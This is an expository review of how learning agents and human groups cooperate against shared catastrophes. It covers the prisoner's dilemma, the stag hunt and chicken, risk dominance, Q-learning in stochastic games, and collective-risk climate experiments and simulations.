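# Cooperation among learning agents when a shared catastrophe is possible

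## Games, learning agents and shared catastrophes

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, by trial and error, to increase their own rewards in a shared environment. The agents may be computer programs or may represent people, firms or governments in a model. Some of this research studies disasters that strike the whole group when too few members contribute to preventing them. Each member would gain by letting the others contribute instead, so it is unclear in advance whether the group will learn to prevent the disaster.

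Airline baggage gives a small example. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, imagined two airlines that pass bags to each other and must each decide whether to screen the luggage that passengers check in with them. They had in mind Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline destroyed in 1988. In their numerical example screening costs 95. An airline that skips it runs a 10% risk of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. It also endangers the other airline, which then has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a transferred bag however carefully it screens at its own counters. The model counts at most one disaster per airline, so when neither screens, each faces a total risk of 28% (its own 10%, plus 20% of the remaining 90%). Leaving out ordinary income, the expected payoffs are as follows, with airline 1's first:

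| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | −95, −95 | −295, −100 |
| Airline 1 skips | −100, −295 | −280, −280 |

Each airline does best by matching the other's choice. If airline 2 screens, airline 1 can spend 95 to eliminate an expected loss of 100. If airline 2 skips screening, airline 1 would spend 95 to lower its expected loss by only 80, from 280 to 200.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Leaving aside strategies that involve tossing a coin, this game has two: both airlines screen, or both skip. Joint skipping costs each airline 185 more than joint screening, yet once both are skipping, neither has a reason to stop. In a later paper on such risks, *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) acknowledged that it is not clear which equilibrium will emerge. In *Learning to Resolve Social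 Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) trace the difficulty to classical game theory's assumption that all players expect the same equilibrium. The theory does not explain how they come to expect it. Agents that learn by trial and error start without this shared expectation, and whether the two airlines end up screening depends on what each happens to try early on and how strongly it reacts to the results.

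### Four payoffs, three games

A player cooperates by giving something up to help the group, and defects by keeping it and leaving the effort to others. In a symmetric game with two players and these two actions, game theorists write R (reward) for what each player gets when both cooperate and P (punishment) for what each gets when both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (the temptation). For the airlines, R is −95, S is −295, T is −100 and P is −280.

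The order of these four numbers determines what kind of game the players are in. Fatima and colleagues single out three orders in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, although cooperating is not always the better choice for either of them. The tables below rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the row player's rank first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S:

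| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The airlines would face the same problem if screening cost 150. Skipping it would then be cheaper for each airline whatever the other did, though both would still prefer that both screen than that neither does.

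The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here R > T ≥ P > S:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

At the original cost of 95, the airlines' game is a stag hunt. Neither player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, and the only reason to defect is the worry that the other will.

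In chicken, T > R > S > P:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both players, so a player that expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. Leaving out randomized strategies, as before, the game has two equilibria, and in each of them one player cooperates while the other defects and benefits. A shared danger has this form when either party could avert it alone and would find that worth doing, but each would prefer that the other did it.

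Fatima and colleagues describe the obstacle to cooperation as greed in chicken (T > R) and as fear in the stag hunt (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Authors disagree on whether the stag hunt is a dilemma. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, treats it as a problem of equilibrium selection, since neither player would want to deviate from the outcome that is best for the pair. Many researchers use the broader term mixed-motive game for any situation in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

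### Risk dominance and basins of attraction

In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives both players a higher payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then yields (R + S)/2 on average and defecting yields (T + P)/2, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P. The ranks in the stag hunt table add up to 5 on both sides, so risk dominance depends on the sizes of the payoffs and not only their order. With the airlines' figures, R + S is −390 and T + P is −380, so skipping is risk-dominant.

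A difference of 10 may look slight next to losses in the hundreds, but it demands a good deal of confidence from the airlines. If the other player cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns xR + (1 − x)S and defecting earns xT + (1 − x)P. The two are equal at

x* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

which for the airlines is 15 / (5 + 15), or 0.75. An airline should screen only if it puts the chance that the other one screens above 75%.

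The same threshold divides up the possible starting points of a learning process. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given outcome. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains the idea with two players who each hold a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate. Each player chooses the better action given that belief, then adjusts the belief after seeing what the other did. If both beliefs start above x*, both players cooperate, and seeing each other cooperate raises their beliefs further. If both start below x*, both players defect, and their beliefs fall further. If one starts above and one below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. Suppose the airlines' two starting beliefs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then one in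 sixteen starting points is certain to lead to joint screening, nine in sixteen are certain to lead to joint skipping, and the outcome from the other six depends on the learning rule.

Results on large populations are similar. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, recount that when agents care only about average payoffs, usually choose the best reply and occasionally err, the risk-dominant equilibrium is often the one that survives in the long run. But they also prove that agents with a strong enough taste for risk settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

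A different learning rule can also reverse the outcome. In the simulations of *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018), agents that followed a standard reinforcement rule settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt, while agents that also took account of how satisfied they were with an action settled on the payoff-dominant one. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* describes a stag hunt in which players learn whom to meet as well as what to do. The payoff is 1 for hunting stag together, 0.75 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so the threshold is again 75% and hunting hare is again risk-dominant. The players nevertheless coordinated sometimes on stag and sometimes on hare, depending partly on how quickly they changed strategy. The payoffs give a reasonable first guess about where learners will end up, but predicting the outcome also requires studying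 how they learn.

### When the world itself can change

A single payoff table describes a world that stays the same whatever the players do. Many disasters change the world, so researchers model them with stochastic games, also known as Markov games. A stochastic game has a set of states and specifies the actions each agent can take in each one. The current state and the actions of all the agents determine the rewards and the probability of moving to each possible next state.

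Barfuss gives an example with two agents and two states, one prosperous and one degraded. In the prosperous state, each agent can put 5 into a common pot, which grows by a fifth and is split evenly. The payoffs are R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0, a prisoner's dilemma. Each defector also adds 10 percentage points to the probability of collapse into the degraded state at that step, so the risk is zero when both cooperate and 20% when both defect. Both agents get −5 at the step when the collapse happens and at every step in the degraded state, whatever they do. The chance of recovery is 1% per step, so a collapse lasts 100 steps on average.

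Averaging the immediate risk of collapse into the prosperous state's payoffs gives R = 1, S = −2.3, T = 2.2 and P = −1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that considers only the present step will defect. Defecting harms the agent mainly through the hundred or so bad steps that may follow. How much those steps matter to the agent depends on its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ = 0.99.

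### Q-learning

Q-learning is a rule by which an agent can learn to act in such a world without knowing the rewards or the probabilities beforehand. The agent keeps one number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The number is its running estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step it corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

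Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the step's value, as judged after taking it, and the agent's earlier estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to its estimate in one update. An agent with a small learning rate retains more of its past experience (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*).

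Suppose an agent in Barfuss's prosperous state, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, currently estimates the value of cooperating at 4 and of defecting at 6, and its highest estimate for the degraded state is −20. It defects while the other agent cooperates. Nine times out of ten, the world stays prosperous and the agent gets 3. The step is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, which is 2.4 above the old estimate for defecting, so that estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 6.24. One time in ten, the world collapses and the agent gets −5. The step is then worth −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23, which is 29 below the old estimate, so the estimate falls to 3.1 and cooperating ranks higher. An agent may thus raise its estimate for defecting many times by small amounts before a collapse lowers it sharply.

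An agent that always took its highest-ranked action would never discover that it had underestimated another action. In the most common version of the rule, the agent therefore picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the one it ranks highest. The rate can change during training. In an example from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), two agents start by acting entirely at random (ε = 1), and the rate falls to 0.05 over the first 80,000 steps.

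*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for a single agent in a world with fixed rules, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if the number of states and actions is finite and the learning rate meets certain conditions. This guarantee no longer holds with several learners. An independent learner is an agent that treats the others as part of its environment and does not model their learning. When the others change what they do, an action that used to bring high rewards can start to bring low ones, for no reason the independent learner can see.

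Researchers use several definitions of convergence for a group of learners. Albrecht and colleagues mean that the agents' joint strategy approaches a solution of the game, such as an equilibrium, as their experience grows without limit. In weaker senses, the agents' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium while their actual behaviour keeps changing, or only their average rewards approach those of an equilibrium. In large simulations, researchers often just watch the rewards until they level off, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that this may establish nothing about whether the agents have reached an equilibrium.

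Learning can fail to converge even in two-player games. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised form of Q-learning with infinitely small learning steps. In both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium only under certain conditions. When it doesn't converge in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' behaviour can vary chaotically, and their average reward is then higher than it would be under mutual defection.

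### Where the research comes from

Research on this problem draws on three lines of work. The first consists of experiments on climate cooperation, in which people pay into a common fund and may lose the money they have kept if the fund misses its target (the collective-risk dilemma). The second uses equations to study evolutionary and learning dynamics. Evolutionary models mostly assume that agents copy more successful neighbours, whereas reinforcement learners, as Zheng and colleagues stress, adjust their behaviour based on their own results. Evolutionary and learning dynamics are mathematically related, and Wolfram Barfuss, in his section of *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), explains that this link allows researchers to analyse a group of learners as a single dynamical system. The third, deep multi-agent learning, trains neural networks in much larger simulated worlds.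 These worlds usually have no ready-made "cooperate" action, so the agents have to learn how to cooperate from scratch.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

Researchers model catastrophes in different ways, and the choice affects what agents can learn from them. In the airline game and the usual collective-risk dilemma, the disaster is a final lottery. After the players make their choices, chance decides once whether they lose, and the game ends. If the players care only about averages, the modeller can replace the lottery with its expected loss, as Kunreuther and Heal did, and enter that loss in a payoff table. Simulated learners typically replay the game, often thousands of times, and keep their estimates from one game to the next, so they can learn the odds of disaster by experiencing it repeatedly.

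Barfuss's degraded state is a disaster that the agents can leave. They keep acting and learning while it lasts, although in his example nothing they do speeds up the recovery. If γ = 0.9 and both agents always cooperate in the prosperous state, that state is worth 10 to each of them (a reward of 1 per step, discounted and summed), and the degraded state is worth about −45.

Some disasters can happen only once. Heal and Kunreuther give death, extinction and bankruptcy as examples. In a stochastic game, such an event is an absorbing state, which agents can never leave, and Barfuss excludes these states from his framework. An agent can't use what it learns from its own extinction, so it would have to learn to avoid extinction without ever experiencing it. Simulations can get around this by restarting the agents with their memories intact, but the agents then learn about the catastrophe as a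 chance event that can happen repeatedly.

It is also hard to say how bad such an end should be for the agent. If the modeller sets all rewards after the end to zero, the agent loses only the rewards it would otherwise have earned, which are worth 10 for an agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9. Extinction, at 0, is then better than Barfuss's degraded state, at −45. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the loss to 100, so the agent's incentive to avoid extinction depends heavily on two numbers that the modeller picks.

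## How cost, risk and threshold decide which game is played

The game two agents play can change with how much protection each contribution provides, even if the disaster, its odds and the cost of helping to prevent it stay the same. The protection from one agent's contribution may depend on whether the other contributes too.

Suppose that contributing costs an agent c = 10 and that each of the two agents loses L = 100 if the disaster happens. If neither contributes, the disaster happens with probability p = 50%, so each loses 50 on average. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff should contribute if doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than c/L, or 10 percentage points. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's first, under three rules for preventing the disaster.

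| | Both must contribute | One contribution is enough | Each contribution cuts the risk by 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −44, −44 |
| Only agent 1 contributes | −60, −50 | −10, 0 | −52, −42 |
| Neither contributes | −50, −50 | −50, −50 | −50, −50 |

When both must contribute, an agent's contribution lowers the probability by 50 points if the other agent also contributes, and otherwise has no effect. This is a stag hunt, like the airlines' game, and both refusing is always an equilibrium. Both contributing is an equilibrium when the expected loss pL exceeds c, which here means a risk above 10%. It is risk-dominant only when R + S > T + P, which with these payoffs becomes −2c − pL > −2pL, or pL > 2c, so the risk must exceed 20%. At a risk of 15%, two agents that already trust each other can keep contributing, but an agent that thinks the other equally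 likely to contribute or refuse should refuse. An agent should contribute if it thinks the chance that the other will contribute is above c/(pL), which is two in three at a risk of 15% and one in five at 50%.

If one contribution is enough, a second one is wasted. An agent should contribute only if it expects the other to refuse, so for any risk above 10% this is chicken (with a tie, since a contributor gets −10 whatever the other does). The game has two equilibria in which only one agent contributes, and a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the other agent refuses with probability q, an agent's expected loss is q × pL if it refuses and c if it contributes. These are equal in the mixed equilibrium, so q = c/(pL). At a risk of 50%, each agent refuses 20% of the time, both refuse 4% of the time, and the disaster strikes 2% of the time. At a risk of 20%, each agent refuses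 half the time, and the disaster strikes 5% of the time. Disasters are more frequent at the lower risk because each agent relies more often on the other to contribute.

If each contribution cuts the risk by d = 8 percentage points, whatever the other agent does, contributing costs an agent 10 and saves it 8 on average. It also saves the other agent 8, so the pair gains 16 for every 10 spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is any case where c lies between dL and 2dL, which here means that d is between 5 and 10 points. If d were above 10 points, each agent would contribute for its own sake, and if it were below 5, contributing wouldn't be worthwhile even for the pair. Changing the initial risk doesn't affect the agents' choices if d stays the same, so both would still refuse to contribute if the risk were 90% instead of 50%.

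A higher probability of disaster therefore strengthens the case for contributing in the first two columns of the table but has no effect in the last. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, reach a similar conclusion for a family of games. They let the probability of disaster fall in any way as total contributions rise, and find that the shape of this curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

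### The collective-risk dilemma

The standard version with more players comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player privately gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund, then sees what the others gave. If the fund holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have not given. If it holds less, then with probability p they lose everything they have kept. Players never get their contributions back. To split the target equally, each player would give 20 units, or 2 per round.

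*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) derives the equilibria of this game as a benchmark for how language models play it. The derivation assumes that players care about average payoffs and that the risk is below 100%. The proof works through the possible final sizes of the fund.

1. *The fund is empty.* One player can add at most 40, far short of 120, so giving anything would only reduce what that player might keep. Nobody gains by changing, and this is an equilibrium at every risk below 100%.
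2. *The fund holds something, but less than 120.* Anyone who gave could have given nothing instead. The group would still have missed the target, and that player would have had more to keep if the disaster didn't strike. This is not an equilibrium.
3. *The fund holds more than 120.* All gifts are even numbers, so it holds at least 122, and someone could have given 2 less without endangering the target. This is not an equilibrium either.
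4. *The fund holds exactly 120.* Giving more would be a waste. Giving less would make the group miss the target, and a player who is going to cause that does best to give nothing at all, which leaves 40(1 − p) on average. A player who has given x keeps 40 − x. It has no reason to change if 40 − x is at least 40(1 − p), which means that x is at most 40p.

Six players who each give at most 40p can collect at most 240p, and this reaches 120 only if p is at least one half. When p is at least one half, everyone giving 20 meets the condition. So giving nothing is always an equilibrium, and reaching the target is an equilibrium only at a risk of 50% or more. (At 100%, giving nothing is still an equilibrium, but so are many other ways of missing the target, since the players then lose everything whatever they gave.)

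The risk also determines whether the group should want to reach the target. Players who split the target equally keep 20 each. Players who give nothing keep 36 on average at a risk of 10%, 20 at a risk of 50% and only 4 at a risk of 90%. When the risk is below 50%, a group of players who care only about average payoffs does best to give nothing and accept the risk.

When the risk is above one half, the game combines the stag hunt's problem of trusting others to contribute with chicken's problem of deciding who contributes. At a risk of 90%, any player will accept giving up to 36 if the target depends on it. So it is an equilibrium for four players to give 30 each and two to give nothing, although the four keep only 10 each while the two keep 40 each. Huynh and colleagues also prove that in any one game, a player who gives less always has a higher expected payoff than one who gives more, whether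 or not the group succeeds.

If the players do not randomize, playing over ten rounds does not change which totals are possible in equilibrium. A player can always secure 40(1 − p) by giving nothing throughout, so threats and rewards cannot make it accept less. The players can also reach each of the equilibria above by following fixed schedules that ignore what the others have done. Huynh and colleagues do not claim that following such a schedule remains sensible after another player abandons theirs. A player scheduled to give 2 in the last round would do better to keep the money if the target was already out of reach.

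Trust is harder with more players. Suppose each player gives either 20 or nothing, so all six must give. Giving nothing leaves a player with 40(1 − p) on average. Giving 20 leaves it with 20 if the other five also give, and with 20(1 − p) on average if they don't. Giving is better if the chance that all five others give is above (1 − p)/p, which is 11% at a risk of 90%. If the five decide independently, each must then be about 64% likely to give. At a risk of 60%, each must be about 92% likely to give.

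### What people do

Milinski and colleagues had groups of students play the game for real money, with ten groups at each of three levels of risk. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50%, and none at 10%. At 10%, the players had more to gain by ignoring the target, so those failures don't show a breakdown in cooperation. At 50%, reaching the target and giving nothing were worth the same on average. Missing the target clearly hurt the players only at 90%, where half of the groups still missed it.

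Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, note that most groups fell short by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail. At a risk of 90%, a player who gave 18 in such a group can expect to keep 2.2, while a player in a group that gave nothing can expect to keep 4.

Groups in later experiments at the same level of risk have done much better. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 90% treatment with visitors aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona. All 24 groups with complete data reached the target. They gave more than an equal share early on and stopped once the target was safe, whereas groups in the original experiment had lagged behind an equal split for most of the game and caught up, if at all, in the last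 rounds.

Vicens and colleagues also ran 26 games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. These groups all succeeded too, but the poorest players gave about 71% of what they had, while the richest gave about 47%. Games with unequal endowments also have many equilibria, so it is hard to predict from the theory who will pay.

In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) replaced the lottery with a certain loss of 90% of whatever each player had kept. The expected loss is the same as with a 90% risk of losing everything. In Bonn, where most participants were students, 88% of the 17 groups in this condition reached the target. Luo and colleagues then added a 20% chance of losing all remaining money whatever the group did, expecting this to make people more cautious about contributing. The success rate stayed at 88%, and was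 94% when they also raised the payoffs to compensate.

The later studies differ from the 2008 experiment in several ways, including the participants and what the organisers did with the fund, so it is hard to say why their groups did so much better. Milinski and colleagues found that half the groups succeeded at high risk, but they tested only ten groups at that risk, too few to establish a general rate for human behaviour. Both success and failure are equilibria at that risk, and small differences in what players expect of each other could determine which one a group reaches.

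### Being the contributor who makes the difference

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models how behaviour spreads in a large population that plays many such games. The model randomly assigns members to groups of N, and each either contributes or refuses. If fewer than M members of a group contribute, the group loses L with probability p. People tend to copy those who do better, so the share of contributors, x, grows whenever contributors earn more than refusers.

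As in the two-agent games, contributors pay the full cost c whether or not the disaster strikes. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute. The probability of this is

Γ(x) = [(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)! (N − M)!)] × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M)

and contributors earn more than refusers when Γ(x) is above c/(pL). With two players, Γ(x) is simply x when both must contribute and 1 − x when one is enough, which gives back the two-agent results.

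Without any risk of a loss, contributing never benefits the contributor, and contributors disappear whatever their initial share, as in the usual account of the tragedy of the commons. With a risk of loss, the benefit of contributing depends on how many others contribute. One more contributor rarely helps when contributors are rare, because the group fails anyway, and is usually unnecessary when they are common. In between, a contribution has a fair chance of being decisive. If this chance exceeds c/(pL) at its peak, there are two shares of contributors at which contributing and refusing do equally well. A population that starts below the lower share ends with no contributors, while one that starts above it moves to the higher share and stays there.

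The next table applies the formula to groups of six, with c = 10, L = 100 and p = 50% as before.

| Contributors needed | Share that must contribute at the start | Share contributing in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any above zero | 28% |
| 2 | 5% | 46% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 4 | 37% | 80% |
| 5 | 54% | 95% |
| 6 | 72% | 100% |

The first row is a six-player version of chicken, in which cooperation starts easily but most players leave the contributing to others. The last row is a stag hunt, in which everyone contributes or nobody does. The rows in between combine features of both games. The population must first overcome a barrier to cooperation, and even then some members keep refusing to contribute. A stricter target makes that barrier harder to overcome but produces more contributors once the population is past it.

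The formula also explains why small groups do better. Suppose half of a group must contribute. In a group of four, the chance that one member's contribution is decisive can be as high as 44%. In a group of 48, it never exceeds 12%, because the number of other contributors is so rarely exactly 23. With the same cost and loss, cooperation can persist at any risk above 22.5% in groups of four, 42% in groups of 12, and 86% in groups of 48.

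Chance can carry smaller populations over the barrier. Santos and Pacheco modelled a population of 50 whose members occasionally made mistakes when copying others or switched behaviour at random. When the risk was high, contributors were in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start.

Santos and Pacheco conclude that several regional climate agreements may work better than one world summit. But in their model, each small group has its own target and its own disaster to avert. The advice applies less readily when a single disaster would strike every region if their combined effort fell short.

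An experiment in Kunming, in southern China, found a similar effect of group size. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had students play in groups of 3, 7 or 11 at a risk of 50%, with a target of 20 units per member. Without communication, a little over half of the small groups reached the target, compared with just over 30% of the medium ones and about 10% of the large ones. In other groups, members could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed, and see each other's answers. Over 90% of the small groups then reached the target, as did about 60% of the medium ones and about 20% of the large ones. Groups without communication mostly gave up once they fell behind. Groups that could communicate kept trying, and those that failed usually missed the target by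 a little. The results were much the same in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries.

Santos and Pacheco's model keeps the cost and the risk fixed, but in practice both may depend on how much people cooperate. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets cooperation, risk and cost change together. Cooperation can emerge and last in this model. But there is also a stable state in which nobody contributes and the risk and the cost are both at their highest. A population that gets close to this worst state will not recover by itself.

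### When to contribute

Players in Santos and Pacheco's model decide once per game, while those in the ten-round version can wait to see what the others do. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated populations in which a player's contribution could depend on how much the fund already held, and more successful strategies spread. At high risk, players who gave a steady amount in every round soon became less common relative to players who gave nothing in the first half and their full fair share in the second.

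In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) find that refusing to contribute is the only equilibrium at low risk, while high risk favours equilibria in which the group gives enough to reach the threshold. Cooperation is hardest at intermediate risk, where it helps if players can spread their contributions over several rounds and react to each other, especially in larger groups.

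Waiting to contribute is a good strategy only under fairly special conditions. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) varied when the loss could happen, and had the risk fall either gradually as contributions rose or sharply at a threshold. Players did well to wait if they knew when the danger would come and could remove it by contributing enough. Contributing early did better when losses could recur or come at an unknown time. The possibility of repeated partial losses was enough for players to contribute.

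### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In all the games with a target so far, the players know exactly how much they must give. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this. In their experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. The players then chose their actual contributions once.

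In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In a second version, the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In a third, the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips. In a fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that made themselves safe |
|---|---|---|
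| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference. With an uncertain threshold, only four of the 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of them still faced an 80% probability of catastrophe. After the draw, all four suffered the loss.

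The value of one more chip explains the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the group is one chip short, buying that chip for €1 saves the buyer €15. If the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 that every chip earns, and €2 to the ten players together. The cheap chips take the group only as far as 100, so every chip that reduces the danger costs €1, more than it is worth to the buyer but less than it is worth to the group. The uncertain threshold has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-agent game where each contribution cut the risk by 8 points.

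Communication did not solve the problem. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures in the basic version happened because one player gave far less than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged, although their groups had proposed higher targets on average.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty it takes to make this switch. Suppose the group has bought enough chips to be completely safe. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have earned, but risks losing €15 with a probability of one divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. The player does not gain on average from buying one fewer if the range is no wider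 than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95). Groups should therefore be able to stay safe if the threshold is between 145 and 155, but not if it is between 140 and 160.

The behaviour of 500 students in Magdeburg changed sharply at about this point. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With ranges of 140 to 160 and 135 to 165, none of the 20 groups avoided it. The share of players who kept their pledges was 98% with a known threshold, 80% with a range of 145 to 155, 55% with 140 to 160 and 18% with 100 to 200. Players facing the wider ranges still gave something, often by buying only their ten cheap chips, although theory predicts that people who care only about their own money would give nothing.

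Simulated populations also do worse when the target is uncertain. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's model, groups reached a known target 95% of the time, but this fell to 80% when the target varied a little at random and 50% when it varied more.

A newer experiment suggests that an uncertain threshold is not always so damaging. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, groups gave about as much with a range of 50 to 150 as with a known threshold. When the average was 150 tokens, uncertainty (a range of 100 to 200) reduced contributions. The result for the lower threshold is unusual,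 since several earlier experiments that required players to give about half of their money found that uncertainty reduced contributions. Still, it shows that a group can do better than its members' separate incentives would suggest, at least when the target is not too demanding.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better information halfway through the game can help a group avoid catastrophe. In an earlier experiment, a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the probability of avoiding catastrophe, compared with groups that received no warning. In the newer experiment, players also learned from the warning that the threshold was higher than they had thought, at around 150 tokens instead of 100. Groups then gave much more in the second half, but their total contributions were not statistically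 significantly higher than those of groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. They had spent five rounds aiming at the lower target, and the rules let a group give at most 100 tokens in the remaining five.

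## Independent learners in collective-risk games

An independent learner in a collective-risk dilemma observes its own action and loss, but not the target, the risk or what the others gave. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) simulated populations of 200 such agents in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*. Each agent's wealth resets before every game, in which six randomly chosen agents decide once whether to contribute a tenth of their wealth. If the group misses its target, then with probability r its members lose 70% of what they have left. When all agents are equally wealthy, three contributions reach the target.

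The agents follow a rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed to describe how people learn in games. An agent has a number for each action, called its propensity. After a game with payoff x, it updates both numbers:

q(action used) ← (1 − φ) q(action used) + x

q(other action) ← (1 − φ) q(other action)

The forgetting parameter φ is 0.001. The agent contributes with probability e^q(C) / (e^q(C) + e^q(D)), where q(C) and q(D) are its propensities to contribute and to refuse. The payoff is the logarithm of the share of its wealth that the agent keeps, so contributing lowers the payoff by 0.105, a disaster lowers it by 1.204, and no payoff is above zero. An agent with equal propensities contributes half the time. If it refuses and a disaster follows, its chance of contributing next time rises to 77%. If it contributes and no disaster follows, the chance falls to 47%, because contributing still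 lowered its payoff.

### Rich and poor learners

Merhej and colleagues trained each population for 2.5 million games, with at least 30,000 per agent, and repeated every simulation five times. They compared populations of equally wealthy agents with populations in which 20% of the agents held half the wealth. In both cases, groups reached the target more often when the risk was higher, but inequality lowered their success.

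A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target and a poor agent's about 21%, so one of each is enough. About a quarter of all groups have no rich members, and these groups need five of their six members to contribute. At a risk of 30%, poor agents contributed 41% of the time, so only 4.5% of the all-poor groups reached the target.

Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, found that unequal populations collected about as much in total as equal ones, yet their groups failed up to twice as often because contributions were unevenly spread across groups. Groups with several rich members collected more than they needed, while all-poor groups fell short. If every agent contributed 62% of the time, 85% of groups would reach the target in an equal population, but only 63% in the unequal one.

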